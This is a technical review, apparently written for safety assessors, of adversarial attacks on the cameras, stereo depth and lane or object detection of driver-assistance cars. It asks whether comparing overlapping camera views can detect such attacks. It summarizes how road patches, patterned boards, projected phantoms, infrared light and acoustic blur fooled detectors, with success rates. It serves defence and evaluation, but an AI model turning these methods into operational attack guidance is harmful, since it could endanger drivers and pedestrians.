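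No test removed the patch from one camera's view while leaving it in the other, so the second view's contribution is unknown. The study also did not record whether FCOS3D, which processes the images separately, detected the same object from both cameras. If the detections had differed, the car's software could have detected the mismatch.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, tested more detectors and reached a less one-sided conclusion. Merged bird's-eye-view networks were no more robust to attacks meant to change the reported type of object, but they tended to be more robust to attacks meant to falsify its position, orientation or velocity. A patch that moves the detected lane resembles the second kind of attack, which is a point in favour of merged networks. However, the researchers placed patches at the centre of each object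 in the image instead of fixing them in space, so the experiment does not isolate what happens when two cameras see the same pattern.

They also found that clean earlier images protected the networks that use them against a single altered image, but that errors could build up when the attack continued over many images. A network's memory should therefore help less against a road patch, which appears in every image.

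Newer attacks have also misled merged networks through physical objects. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey, describes SABER, a method that places specially patterned three-dimensional objects in the scene near the car. These objects continued to affect bird's-eye-view detectors across camera viewpoints and over time, which suggests that the detectors rely heavily on the surroundings of the objects they detect.

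The posters in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* are closer to a road patch because they lie flat on the road. The researchers inserted them into nuScenes images, a few metres straight ahead of or behind the car, and counted how often a detector reported a vehicle within 2 m of the poster's centre. The posters caused such a detection in 63% of attempts against one version of BEVDet and in 37 to 45% against two versions of BEVFormer. An older poster that looked nothing like road surface reached 91% against BEVDet and 83 to 84% against BEVFormer. Even a flat photograph of a real vehicle caused a false detection in up to 45% of attempts, so these detectors do not reliably distinguish flat images from objects with height.

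Overlap probably played no part in those results. A poster straight ahead reaches at most about 13° to the side at 7 m. In a ring of six cameras, the ones next to the front camera point roughly 60° away from it, so they would need a field of view of more than 90° to see the poster. The network received six images, but probably only one contained the poster. The outdoor test with a printed poster used a single front camera, and success ranged from 49% in sunlight to 28% in shade.

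### Road boundaries and lane dividers from six cameras

Online map construction networks draw a map of the road from the car's own cameras as it drives. The map includes the road's edges and the lines between lanes, so this is the multi-camera task closest to lane detection. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* reports that such networks are biased toward symmetrical roads, a weakness that doesn't depend on the number of cameras. Where one edge turns off and the other runs straight, at a fork for example, the network MapTR drew a straight road in roughly a third of the test scenes without any interference.

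The researchers exploited this by shining a flashlight at the cameras or placing a patterned board at the side of the road. In tests on 100 asymmetric nuScenes scenes, a board 3 m wide and 2 m high reduced MapTR's average precision from 48.9% to 39.0% for road edges and from 54.2% to 49.0% for lane dividers. The share of scenes in which a planning program failed to find a path to one or more of its destinations rose from 27% to 44%. A different pattern, meant to make the road seem to turn too early, raised the share of scenes with a planned path that crossed the real road edge from 10% to 21%.

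They then repeated the test with a real car that ran MapTR on six synchronized cameras, each with a 180° view. If the cameras were evenly spaced around the car, nearly every direction would have been in view of three, a far larger overlap than on most production cars. A board 1 m square made MapTR straighten a turning road in seven of eight scenes, compared with one of eight without it. The pattern meant to cause an early turn did so in two of eight, compared with none without it.

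This experiment used real cameras, a physical pattern and a network that detects lanes and road edges, and overlapping views did not prevent the errors. But the board stood upright beside the road, and the researchers recorded images at one chosen location per scene instead of testing a continuous drive. They acknowledge that the effect fades once the car has passed the board, and the pattern failed in two scenes at night. The researchers also did not test a version of the network that processed one camera at a time, so the experiment does not show whether separate lane estimates would have disagreed.

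Comparing cameras would do little against the weakness the board exploits. MapTR filled in the missing turn partly from the opposite edge of the road, which was real and plainly visible. Another camera with a good view of that edge would give the network more of the same misleading hint. Further training on asymmetric roads improved the network's results both with and without an attack, which comparing images would not have done.

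Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *TwinIR*, found by contrast that after an attack on one road edge, another visible edge could preserve enough information for the network to recover the road's true shape. Extra views can therefore help if they show parts of the road that the attacker has left alone. The researchers overcame this by disturbing several places at once with near-infrared light, which cameras register and people hardly see. On nuScenes, the share of scenes with an unreachable destination rose by 25 to 28 percentage points. They used light, not patches, but an attacker with several patches could adapt in the same way.

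End-to-end networks, which go from camera images to a planned path, have given mixed results. Under the attacks on road symmetry, the path planned by one such network, VAD, ended up an average of 3.71 m from the recorded path, compared with 0.77 m normally. The 3.71 m figure does not separate the flashlight attack from the patterned-board attack. In *Off the Rails*, by contrast, a visible patch caused mainly frontal collisions in simulation. On the driving log described in detail, the rates of leaving the road and of driving the wrong way stayed at zero. Over a larger set of logs, one planner's collision rate rose by no more than 3.7 points. A patch that can make a car hit the vehicle in front may therefore be unable to steer it out of its lane.

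### No test yet of a road patch before several car cameras

Three features show how far each experiment is from the situation a lane-centering car would face: what the network had to output, where the pattern was and which cameras saw it.

| Experiment | Network reports | Pattern | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarchoun and colleagues | People | On people, added digitally | Seven views |
| Răduţoiu and colleagues | Objects | On an upright screen | Three real webcams |
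| Zhu, Zhang and colleagues | Objects | On objects, added digitally | Six, recorded |
| *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* | Objects | Flat on the road | Six, recorded; one in the outdoor test |
| *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks* | Road edges and lane dividers | On an upright board beside the road | Six, on a real car |
| Sato and colleagues | Lanes | Flat on the road, simulated or on a scale model | One |

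None of these experiments put a flat, lane-shifting patch on a road in front of several real car cameras. Someone may have done so without publishing it, or in work that these papers do not mention, but an assessor cannot assume a favourable result. In the object experiments, separate detectors sometimes disagreed about a patch, but the viewing angles of a car's cameras make such disagreement less likely. The road-map experiments show that a network with six overlapping views can still draw the road wrongly.

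A supplier who wants credit for overlapping cameras should therefore test its own car on flat markings, placed at the distances where the views overlap, and report the lane detected by each camera separately. The patches should be made for both cameras together, since patches made for one would repeat the easier 2021 experiment. Results from upright screens, or from cameras a metre or two from the pattern, should be treated as weak evidence.

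## Decide how far to trust stereo depth

Stereo depth estimation compares the overlapping views in every image pair to measure distance. It offers little check against a flat patch, which lies at the same distance as the road. An assessor needs to know what a correct depth map can show about a marking and whether a pattern can make the depth map wrong.

### From two images to a distance

Most recent stereo software is a neural network. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, divide its work into four stages. In the first, the network turns each image into features, which are lists of numbers describing the area around each pixel. Both images usually pass through layers with the same weights, so two pictures of the same spot should produce similar features (Wang, Hui and colleagues, 2024, *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial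 Attack on Stereo Networks*).

The network then calculates matching costs. It compares the features of each pixel in the left image with those of pixels in the same row of the right image, shifted by 0, 1, 2 and more pixels, and records how poorly each candidate fits. An image of 384 by 1,248 pixels with 192 candidate disparities would require 92 million matching costs, so networks usually use a coarser grid. A single matching cost is unreliable, so the third stage, aggregation, combines it with those of neighbouring pixels and disparities. This works because most surfaces are smooth, so adjacent pixels usually have similar disparities.

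Finally, the network converts the costs into probabilities and outputs the probability-weighted average disparity. The distance is the focal length times the baseline, divided by the disparity. In the earlier example, with a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a baseline of 30 cm, a disparity of 30 pixels gives 20 m. If the network assigns half the probability to 30 pixels and half to 40, it outputs 35 pixels, or 17.1 m, which matches neither candidate. Some networks add a final step to correct such errors near edges.

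### A correct depth map shows a patch as road

Depth from a single image is always partly a guess, because many different scenes could produce the same picture. According to *Stereopagnosia* (Wong, Mundhra and Soatto, 2020), two images remove the guesswork when the surface is matt and locally smooth, the light is steady, both cameras see the spot, and the spot has enough texture to stand out from its surroundings. The distance then follows from geometry, and the network does not need to rely on what it learned from other scenes.

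A matt printed patch meets all of these conditions. Plain grey asphalt may not, because it can lack texture, and the network then infers the distance from what it learned in training.

The resulting depth map holds one distance per pixel and no information about paint. When these distances are converted into heights above the road, a real lane line, an oil stain and a patch all come out at about zero. The more accurate the depth map is, the more closely the three heights agree, apart from the few millimetres of thickness discussed earlier, so a better stereo network is no better at exposing a flat patch. If a patch does show up in a depth map, the most likely reason is a matching error.

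### Noise that differs between the left and right images

Early attacks on stereo networks disrupted matching by changing pixels directly. Wong and colleagues computed a separate faint perturbation for each image in a stereo pair. They tested three networks on driving scenes from KITTI 2015, counting a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than both 3 pixels and 5%.

| Network | No attack | Weak perturbation (0.002) | Strong perturbation (0.02) |
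|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.3% | 4.2% | 42.1% |
| DeepPruner | 1.2% | 5.9% | 59.9% |
| PSMNet | 3.3% | 38.1% | 97.3% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the stronger perturbation changes each one by at most about 5 brightness levels out of 255. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The attacks in the table adjusted the pixels in one step. With 40 small steps, the error reached about 87% for AANet and 100% for the other two networks, even in well-textured areas where simple matching would have found the right distance. PSMNet, the most fragile, stacks the features of the two images and later layers compute the match, whereas AANet and the third network compare the features explicitly.

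Wang and colleagues targeted the comparison itself, with noise that pushes apart the features of each left pixel and its true partner in the right image. Combined with the older method, this noise raised AANet's average error on KITTI from 0.42 pixels to 164, compared with 48 for the older method alone. For CREStereo, a more robust network, the combination raised the error from 0.61 pixels to 84, compared with 26 for the older method alone. Noise they computed on an ordinary image classifier, without using any stereo network, had a much smaller effect, roughly doubling AANet's average error to about 0.9 pixels.

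No single printed pattern can reproduce this noise, because a matt print changes each road spot in the same way in both images. Wong and colleagues calculated the change to each image independently, so their attack can brighten a spot in one image and darken it in the other. If the signs of the two changes were unrelated, they would differ at about half of spots in any one colour channel. Wang and colleagues' method depends on the mismatch even more, since it is designed to make two pictures of the same spot look different to the network.

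In *DepthVanish* (2025), Xing, Cao and colleagues tried to use such noise as a patch. They pasted the pattern from *Stereopagnosia* into KITTI scenes as one object visible to both cameras, and it caused the intended error in only 2 to 5% of the patch's pixels, depending on the network. They note that the comparison is somewhat unfair because Wong and colleagues had not designed the noise for this use.

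Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by optimizing patches while requiring both cameras to see the same pattern. They attacked each of the four stages in nine networks. Most patches worked on the network they were made for, so this requirement does not rule out an attack. But when the researchers tried each patch on the other eight networks, at least 85% of the combinations had errors in fewer than a tenth of the patch's pixels.

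Hardware problems can also change only one camera's view. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes tests on a commercial stereo camera with one lens cover contaminated. The depth estimate was wrong even though the other lens was clean. Like a fused lane estimate, a single distance doesn't show whether the two views conflicted.

### A defence that uses both images only in training

Researchers have also tried to use the relation between the two images as a defence. *Counteracting Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Rao and colleagues, ICCAD 2020) presents such a method for protecting Stereo R-CNN, a network that finds cars in a stereo pair and estimates their 3D positions.

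An attack that alters the left and right images separately changes the distance between their features, so training includes a penalty that keeps this distance close to its normal value. A second penalty applies to the part of the network that takes both images together. The network uses neither penalty to check the images while the car is driving, and it raises no alarm.

The final method keeps even less of the comparison. To make training practical, Sun and colleagues replaced the first penalty with an upper bound that has one term for the left image and one for the right. Each term only penalizes the effect of small pixel changes on that image's own features. Only the second penalty in the final formula still involves both images.

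The new defence was tested on digital perturbations. Under the strongest attack, average precision for detecting cars in the image fell from 91.1% to 43.1% at KITTI's moderate difficulty level. Ordinary adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, raised it to 49.1%, and the new defence raised it to 49.4%. For three-dimensional boxes, average precision was 34.4% without an attack and 7.6% under attack. Ordinary adversarial training raised it to 10.4% and the new defence to 12.4%. In a few of the other tests, ordinary adversarial training did better.

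The defence would probably do little against a road patch, though Sun and colleagues did not test one. A patch leaves the left and right features about as similar as bare road does, so there is no added mismatch for the first penalty to correct. The patch also changes the pixels by much more than the network was trained to withstand.

### Printed patterns that confuse the matcher

A pattern that looks the same to both cameras can still cause matching errors if the correct match is hard to tell from wrong ones. Repetition is the simplest cause. Suppose a texture repeats every 10 cm across the road. In the example camera pair, 10 cm at 20 m is 10 pixels wide, so disparities of 20, 30 and 40 pixels fit about equally well, even though both images are accurate. Those disparities correspond to depths of 30 m, 20 m and 15 m.

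Xing and colleagues found that repeating a texture across a patch of limited size was not enough to mislead a modern network. RAFT-Stereo estimated a distance of 7.1 m for such a patch 7 m away in a KITTI scene. When they separated the repeats with regular gaps in both directions, the estimate rose to 14.1 m. They then optimized the texture and gaps together to make the patch seem infinitely far away.

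The patch measured 0.89 by 1.26 m, and the researchers optimized it for a distance of 5 m. In KITTI images, it achieved this effect on 97% of its pixels with DeepPruner and 92% with STTR, but only 55% with PSMNet. For a physical test, they fixed printed patches to a white board and photographed it twice with one phone, moving the phone 30 cm between shots. The patch still appeared too far away, but the error was smaller than in the digital images, which they attribute to changes in lighting and imprecision in how they took the pictures.

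Xing and colleagues also tested the patch on a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense D435i. Their depth images show that the patch remained effective when they rotated it about its horizontal and vertical axes, so the attack can work on a finished product. They give no error rates for this test, so a reader can't tell how often it works. They did not test any networks with defences.

The most useful measurements come from PatchHunter, an attack by Liu and colleagues. It searches through combinations of simple visual properties, such as shape, texture and repetition, instead of adjusting individual pixels, and keeps those that cause the largest errors. The patterns it found for the nine networks had much in common and transferred far better than the optimized patterns. In tests, three conventional matching methods that do not use learning also produced badly distorted depth. That matters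 for production cars because the block matching that Shima and colleagues described for Subaru also looks for the best fit among similar pieces of image.

For the physical test, Liu and colleagues fitted a small unmanned vehicle with two industrial cameras, 1.8 m above the ground and 30 cm apart. They set up two patches of about 1 m² in front of the vehicle and drove it toward them, from 10 m away to 2 m away. The table gives the share of each patch's pixels with a wrong disparity, using the same criterion as before.

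| Distance | PatchHunter pattern | Pixel-optimized pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 m | 91% | 44% |
| 4–6 m | 67% | 7% |
| 6–8 m | 37% | 4% |
| 8–10 m | 22% | 8% |

The network's depth estimate was wrong over 55 to 64% of the PatchHunter pattern when the pattern was turned 30° or 45° to either side, and over about 40% in shade and in direct noon sun. The vehicle had no lidar to measure the true distance, so the researchers filled the patch area in each photograph with a single colour, ran the same network on the result and treated its output as correct. The percentages therefore compare the network's estimates for the pattern with its own estimates for a plain board.

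In a third attack, *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2025) covers a whole car with a camouflage texture optimized to make it blend into the depth of its background. The researchers tested it in the CARLA simulator at distances of 3 to 30 m and from all sides. With ordinary paint, 57 to 79% of the car's pixels differed clearly in depth from the surroundings, depending on the network, compared with 6 to 8% with the camouflage. When they ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, it hit the camouflaged car in 62 to 76% of runs and never hit the ordinary one.

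Their physical evidence is weaker. They 3D-printed a sedan at 1:30 scale and took 300 image pairs with two iPhones. The share of clearly distinct pixels fell from 52% to 7% at a listed distance of 12 m, and from 40% to 10% at 24 m. They do not say whether these distances are real or scaled. If they are scaled, the model was 40 and 80 cm from the phones, and the 54 cm baseline of the KITTI cameras would shrink to 1.8 cm, which is hard to achieve with two phones.

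Zhao and colleagues argue that flat patches fail against real stereo geometry, which seems to contradict the other two studies. In their simulation, two older flat patches caused collisions in only 4 to 17% of runs. But the earlier work behind those patches had simply shifted a pattern sideways from one image to the other, and Zhao and colleagues applied them to a curved car body. Neither condition holds for Liu and colleagues, who photographed real boards with real cameras. Zhao and colleagues' test of their own texture is more persuasive evidence that geometry matters. When they optimized it with both images rendered from the left camera's position, it changed the estimated depth of about 2% of the car's pixels, compared with 57% with the correct positions. An attacker therefore has to model the second camera properly, which the ground-plane mapping makes easy for a road marking.

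### From an upright board to the road

None of the three studies tested a pattern lying on the road. Several of the PatchHunter researchers had earlier used road markings to attack single-camera depth networks, but those networks have no disparity to check the pattern against.

A camera sees the road at a shallow angle, so a patch lying on it covers far fewer rows of the image than the same patch on an upright board. With the example camera, 1.4 m above the road, a 10 cm square block on an upright board 20 m away covers 10 by 10 pixels. Lying on the road, the block is still 10 pixels wide but less than one row high, so details along the road blur together. A patch 1.2 m long covers 120 rows upright and 8 on the road. The viewing angle at that distance is 4.0°, equivalent to tilting the board back by 86°, while Liu and colleagues turned their patches by no more than 45°.

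This angle may not offer much protection. The network searches for matches sideways, and the angle doesn't make a pattern narrower, so a pattern that repeats across the road still repeats in the image. Road patches can also be long, and a 24 m patch, a length Sato and colleagues tested, fills almost 200 image rows if it begins 10 m ahead of the camera. But the error in the PatchHunter test fell quickly with distance, and most of the road that matters for lane centering lies beyond 10 m. It is still an open question whether repeated patterns on asphalt can mislead a car's stereo system at those distances.

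An attacker who wants to move the detected lane would also gain little by corrupting the depth estimate. For the pattern that repeats every 10 cm and lies 20 m away, a matched disparity of 20 pixels would make the road appear to have a hole 70 cm deep. A disparity of 40 pixels would make an obstacle 35 cm high appear only 15 m away. Either error could make the car brake or warn the driver. A patch that shifts the lane works better when the depth map is correct, which takes no effort from the attacker.

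A stereo depth error could also cause a lane detection error. The GOLD system ignored possible lane markings wherever stereo found an obstacle. In a system with that rule, a false obstacle over a real lane line would cause the system to ignore the line. None of the studies tested this, but an assessor should ask what the lane detector does with areas that the depth map marks as raised.

### What a depth check can certify

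When the matching is reliable, a depth map can show that a marking has no substantial height. *Lost and Found* detected objects 5 cm high at 20 m, so software of that quality could rule out a box or a plank. A depth map can also expose a flat picture that another network has misclassified as a vehicle. But it cannot distinguish a patch from a lane line, since both are flat.

The certificate also depends on correct stereo matching. The usual error measure is a weak check on this because it ignores disparity errors of up to 3 pixels. In the example at 20 m, a 3-pixel error is the difference between a flat road and a bump 13 cm high. A network could score zero errors and still miss such a bump, so a supplier who quotes this measure should also give the error in height above the road.

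Matching costs can show ambiguity that the final distance does not. When several disparities fit almost equally well, the software can mark the distance as uncertain instead of averaging the candidates. This mark is not evidence of an attack, because paving stones 10 cm wide would cause the same ambiguity as the repeated texture above. A carefully made patch may not cause any.

Retraining helps mainly against known patterns. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on images containing their patterns, and errors on those patterns fell from more than 70% of the patch's pixels to 5% or less. New patterns designed to fool the retrained networks still caused errors in 29 to 34% of the pixels. They also suggest using lidar to measure distance directly. Lidar could expose a false hole or obstacle in the stereo depth map, but where the stereo system correctly measures a patch as flat, lidar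 would give the same result.

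## List the attacks and faults that comparing views does catch

Comparing two views works well against anything that changes one camera's image but not the other's. Dirty lenses, failing electronics and image tampering can all do this, and these problems alone could justify the comparison. Whether the comparison catches a problem depends mostly on where the problem occurs: on the road, in front of one lens, inside one camera, or in the data after it leaves the camera.

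### Projected pedestrians and projected lane lines

If something on the road misleads the software, every camera facing it sees it, so the images can help only if they contain something that contradicts what the software has detected. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) studies phantoms, which are depthless objects, projected onto a surface or shown on a screen, that a driver-assistance system treats as real. Images of phantoms sometimes contain such a contradiction.

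Nassi and colleagues tested a Tesla Model X, with two generations of Tesla's hardware, and the Mobileye 630, a driver-warning device. On a closed road, a Tesla driving at 18 mph (29 km/h) slowed to 14 mph (23 km/h) for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the asphalt. A Tesla also stopped in the middle of a road for a stop sign that the researchers had shown for 125 milliseconds in a billboard advertisement. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* also lists lanes among the phantom images and reports that cars could veer into oncoming traffic.

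Two cameras can expose a projected pedestrian but not a projected lane line. The stereo pair from the earlier examples has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a baseline of 30 cm and a height of 1.4 m. If a real pedestrian stands 20 m ahead, a knee half a metre above the road has a disparity of 30 pixels. If a projected pedestrian appears to stand at the same distance, the light that looks like a knee falls on asphalt 31 m away and has a disparity of 19 pixels. This 11-pixel gap far exceeds any matching error discussed so far. A projected lane line 20 m ahead has the same 30-pixel disparity as a painted one.

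An image check based on the ground-plane mapping would not raise an alarm for either projection, because both are flat. A real pedestrian would cause a mismatch between the views. If the object detector detects a person standing there but the views match, software that compares the two results can treat this as evidence of a phantom.

The software must also be allowed to overrule the detector. The Tesla braked for a picture of a pedestrian, although its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have measured anything solid there. Nassi and colleagues suspect that it follows a "better safe than sorry" policy. That is reasonable, because ignoring a real pedestrian is worse than braking for a picture.

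The researchers' own countermeasure, GhostBusters, uses a single camera. Four small neural networks each examine one aspect of a detected road sign: how much light it gives off, whether its surroundings suit a sign, whether its surface looks like a sign's, and how its apparent depth behaves. A fifth network combines their results. The depth network uses shifts in the picture between successive images as the car moves, so it doesn't need a second camera. On test images the team recorded at night with a dashcam, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms.

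According to the GhostBusters paper, depth does not help when a phantom imitates something flat, such as a road sign, so the other three networks have to catch it. Two of those three would probably do little against a projected lane line, because a line belongs on a road and the surface behind it really is asphalt. Unusual brightness might still reveal a projection, but a printed patch gives off no light of its own. GhostBusters was trained and tested on road signs, so its results do not cover lane lines.

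*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* includes projected lane lines on a test track. It distinguishes digital perturbations, which exploit a weakness in the network, from phantoms, which exploit the network's intended function of finding things that look like lane lines. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes a related attack using anamorphic art, pictures distorted so that they look solid from a chosen position. Detectors mistook the pictures for vehicles, apparently because of local details such as wheels and rear edges. A second camera a few centimetres away would see almost the same illusion, so its detector would probably make the same mistake, but a depth measurement could show that the vehicle was flat.

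### Dirt, glare and lasers in front of one lens

A sticker, a smear of mud or a raindrop on one lens doesn't block the other camera's view of the road, so the image check finds a difference. How that difference moves helps to identify the cause. A difference caused by dirt on a lens stays at the same pixels, whereas one caused by a bump or a puddle moves down the image with the road.

Dirt on a lens is out of focus, so it usually produces a smooth smudge. Subtracting the average brightness of each small block, which an earlier section suggested for removing exposure differences, would also remove much of the smudge. The road's texture would still have less contrast behind the dirt than in the other image, so the software should measure contrast separately.

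The output check reacts only if the dirt hides or displaces a lane line. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, report critical failure when dirt covers about 20% of the lens, and poor performance once droplets cover more than 15%. Those figures are for signs and traffic lights. A lane line fills a long strip of the image, so a lane detector can often bridge a gap in it.

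Joshi and colleagues used two forward cameras, one with a 50° view for distances up to 50 m and one with a 25° view for 10 to 200 m, similar to the ordinary and telephoto cameras in many cars. The paper describes its method as validation between the two views, but its published algorithm never tests whether the two cameras agree. The algorithm simplifies each image, using coarser colour values for one camera and a smoothing filter for the other, and runs the detector on both. It then calculates the entropy of each result, a measure of how uncertain the detector is, and keeps the result with the lower entropy. Finally, it takes a weighted vote over five to seven successive images.

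Keeping the more certain camera's answer makes sense when glare or dirt has made the other camera uncertain. It is risky under attack, because an adversarial pattern can make a detector both wrong and certain. Suppose the detectors must choose between two signs. Camera A assigns 99% probability to the wrong sign, an entropy of 0.08 bits, and camera B assigns 90% to the right one, an entropy of 0.47 bits. The algorithm keeps A's answer because its entropy is lower, and so discards the disagreement that was the only warning of an error.

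The complete defence reduced the share of disturbed images that the detector misread from 37.4% to 18.2%. A step called cross-view validation accounts for 3.7 points of that reduction, but Joshi and colleagues list the choice by entropy as a separate step, so it is unclear what the validation step did. Attacks designed against the defence raised the share to 26.4%. The authors photographed only 15 disturbances in the real world, which they consider too few for statistical significance.

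An attacker can cause glare deliberately by aiming light at a camera. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023), a paper on sound-activated patches, summarizes earlier work in which lasers blinded or destroyed a camera, or added coloured strips to its image. Another group used lens flare to mislead traffic-sign recognition. If the light enters only one lens, the two images cannot match. But it is hard to hit only one of two cameras 5 cm apart. From 50 m away, a beam 0.06° wide covers both, and a flashlight covers every camera on the windshield.

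### Sound, interference and misalignment inside one camera

Some cameras steady their images using motion sensors. Sound at the right frequency makes these sensors register movement that isn't happening, and the stabilizer blurs the image by correcting for it. TPatch combines this effect with a printed pattern that a detector ignores in a sharp image but misreads in a blurred one. An attacker could leave such a patch at the roadside, where it would affect only the car the sound reaches.

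Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on a small self-driving vehicle with a front-mounted smartphone as its camera. Over the 150 successive images where the attack worked best in each drive, a patch on a stop sign hid the sign in every image, and a patch on a board made the detectors report a non-existent stop sign in 86.4% of images on average. With a loudspeaker array at the roadside, the attack worked from up to about 6 m. The same sound without a patch hid a stop sign in only 3.3% of images, so blur alone did little. The vehicle drove at no more than 15 km/h, and the researchers did not test the attack on lane detection.

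The study never compares two cameras. It discusses defences that include shielding the motion sensors, comparing each image's quality with the previous one, adding lidar and consulting maps, but not adding a second camera. A second camera that the sound did not affect would still help a great deal. Only one of the two images would be blurred, which the image check could detect on any textured road. Only one of the two detectors would report a stop sign, which an output check for signs could detect.

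Comparing views can catch a tone that blurs one camera by disturbing its motion-sensor stabilization, as long as the other camera stays sharp. The two smartphone models that Zhu and colleagues tested responded to different frequencies, so a single tone might blur only one of two dissimilar cameras. Two identical cameras behind the same windshield would probably both blur, and if they blur in the same direction, the image check can miss it. In a level stereo pair, the ground-plane mapping shifts each row of the image sideways as a unit. Smearing a row and then shifting it therefore gives the same result as shifting it and then smearing it, so the two blurred images still match. An assessor can settle part of the question of whether a tone could blur both cameras by asking whether they use motion-sensor stabilization.

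Electromagnetic interference acts on the electronics between the sensor and the computer and leaves coloured strips in the image. If it reaches only one camera, the image check detects large differences wherever there are strips. The output check detects it only if the strips cover a lane line or the detector mistakes a strip for a line. Interference that reaches two cameras would go unnoticed only if it put the same strips in matching places in both images.

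Misalignment is the fault the image check catches best. Suppose a knock turns one camera of the example pair sideways by 0.1°. Every disparity changes by 3.5 pixels, so the road stops matching across the whole image. The lane computed from that camera moves by only 3.5 cm at 20 m, which is too little for an output check to catch. The camera would have to turn by 2.1° to move the lane at that distance by 0.735 m, the highway criterion for a successful attack.

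However, software that estimates the road plane afresh from each image pair can hide this fault. It fits a straight line to the disparities, so a constant shift of 3.5 pixels looks the same as the car pitching by 0.47°, about half the pitch assumed in the earlier braking example. To catch a turned camera, the software needs either another source for the pitch, such as a motion sensor, or a record of whether the estimated pitch stays off zero for the whole drive.

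### Changes to one camera's data

An attacker who can alter one image stream has to leave the other intact or alter it consistently. In the first case, adding the noise from the earlier example to only one stream raises the mean squared difference between the images from 8 to 24, compared with 40 when both images have unrelated noise of that size.

Comparing views also catches a delayed or repeated image. At 72 km/h, a stream that runs one image late shows the road from a metre further back. A spot 20 m ahead then appears 21 m ahead, about 7 rows higher in the image, and the road texture no longer matches the other camera's view. The output check would normally miss this on a straight road, because straight lane lines look the same a metre further on.

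If someone instead changes the lane that the software has computed from one camera, the images still match and only the output check can find the difference. The simulated attack on the Toyota Camry described in the introduction was of this kind. A lane computed separately from a second camera would have contradicted it.

### AD² and its perfect scores

AD², the detector by Sahu and colleagues described in the introduction, addresses three of these causes: acoustic blur, electromagnetic interference and digital ghost objects. It takes six images, from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments, and condenses each to a list of 64 numbers.

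AD²'s two comparison modules use attention, which recalculates each list as a weighted mixture of all the lists, with weights that depend on how the lists relate to each other. The spatial block compares the three cameras, and the temporal block compares the two moments. AD² then classifies the later moment as normal or as one of the three attacks.

The researchers first measured how the attacks affect driving by running two driving networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130 m route in the CARLA simulator. Both networks also use lidar, which the attacks left untouched. Continuous blur cut Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13 and raised its average distance from the lane centre from 0.23 m to 1.47 m. Interfuser's average distance rose from 0.14 m to 5.13 m. The ghost objects caused collisions and cut Transfuser's score to 1.1 in the worst run, but the average distance stayed between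 0.10 m and 0.38 m for both networks. An output check that compares lanes might therefore have missed an attack that made the car crash.

To train and test the detector, they recorded images while Transfuser drove, then added the three kinds of disturbance by computer. They trained AD² on 11,210 samples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another, of which 1,780 were normal. The table compares AD² with CyberDet, which looks for telltale differences between neighbouring pixels, and with a simple measure of image sharpness.

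| Detector | Overall accuracy | Blur found | Ghost objects found | Interference found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD² | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CyberDet | 98.1% | 100% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| Sharpness measure | 58.5% | 100% | 0% | 12% |

AD² is also smaller than CyberDet, with 1.1 million parameters against 23.5 million, and faster, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a GPU instead of 0.26. It detects these three disturbances well in simulated images. CyberDet found nearly all the attacks from traces within the images, which supports the introduction's doubt about how much the comparison between cameras contributed. Results for a version of AD² without the spatial block would have settled the question, but Sahu and colleagues did not report any.

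Sahu and colleagues' attacks also disturbed all three cameras at once, so the test has no case in which a clean camera contradicts a disturbed one, which is where overlap should help most. The attackers knew nothing about the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that evading it would require sound or interference patterns too precise to be practical, but this does not apply to ghost objects, which an attacker adds directly to the pixels.

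None of AD²'s four classes covers markings on the road, so its scores are no evidence about road-surface patches. It would have to assign an image of a patched road to one of those classes, most likely "normal" because the image has no blur, strips or added pixels, but nobody has tested this.

### One cause that reaches every camera

Each of these faults can also affect all the cameras together, which makes the comparison much less useful. Cameras behind the same windshield share its dirt, fog and rain, although the drops fall in different places. Low sun shines into every camera that faces it. A new windshield can shift a bracket that holds both cameras, leaving them aligned with each other but not with the car. If the bracket turns by 1°, both cameras place the lane 35 cm to the side at 20 m, so comparing their views doesn't reveal the error.

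Shared electronics create the same problem. In a device like the comma four, the cameras sit in one housing and OpenPilot processes their images, so an intruder who controls the device could alter both road images, or both lane estimates if the software computed two. Replaying old images that both cameras recorded at the same moments would pass a comparison of either images or lanes. Cameras in different places, with separate cables and different sensors, are less likely to fail together but harder to align.

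The table lists the expected result for each cause. Few of the studies compared two cameras directly, so most entries are inferred from the geometry and from how the cause acts. The output check assumes that each camera produces its own lane estimate.

| Cause | Image check | Output check |
|---|---|---|
| Road-surface patch | Images agree | Lanes disagree only if the patch misleads one detector and not the other |
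| Projected lane line | Images agree | As for a patch |
| Projected pedestrian | Images agree, which contradicts a standing person | Lanes agree |
| Dirt or sticker on one lens | Images disagree at fixed pixels | Lanes disagree if it hides or moves a line |
| Glare or laser light in one lens | Images disagree | Lanes disagree if a line disappears or moves |
| Acoustic blur in one camera | Images disagree on textured road | Lanes disagree if the blur hides or moves a line |
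| Interference in one camera | Images disagree at the strips | Lanes disagree if strips cover or imitate a line |
| One camera out of alignment | Images disagree everywhere, unless the software absorbs the shift as pitch | Lanes agree until the error is large |
| Late or repeated images from one camera | Images disagree on textured road | Lanes usually agree on a straight road |
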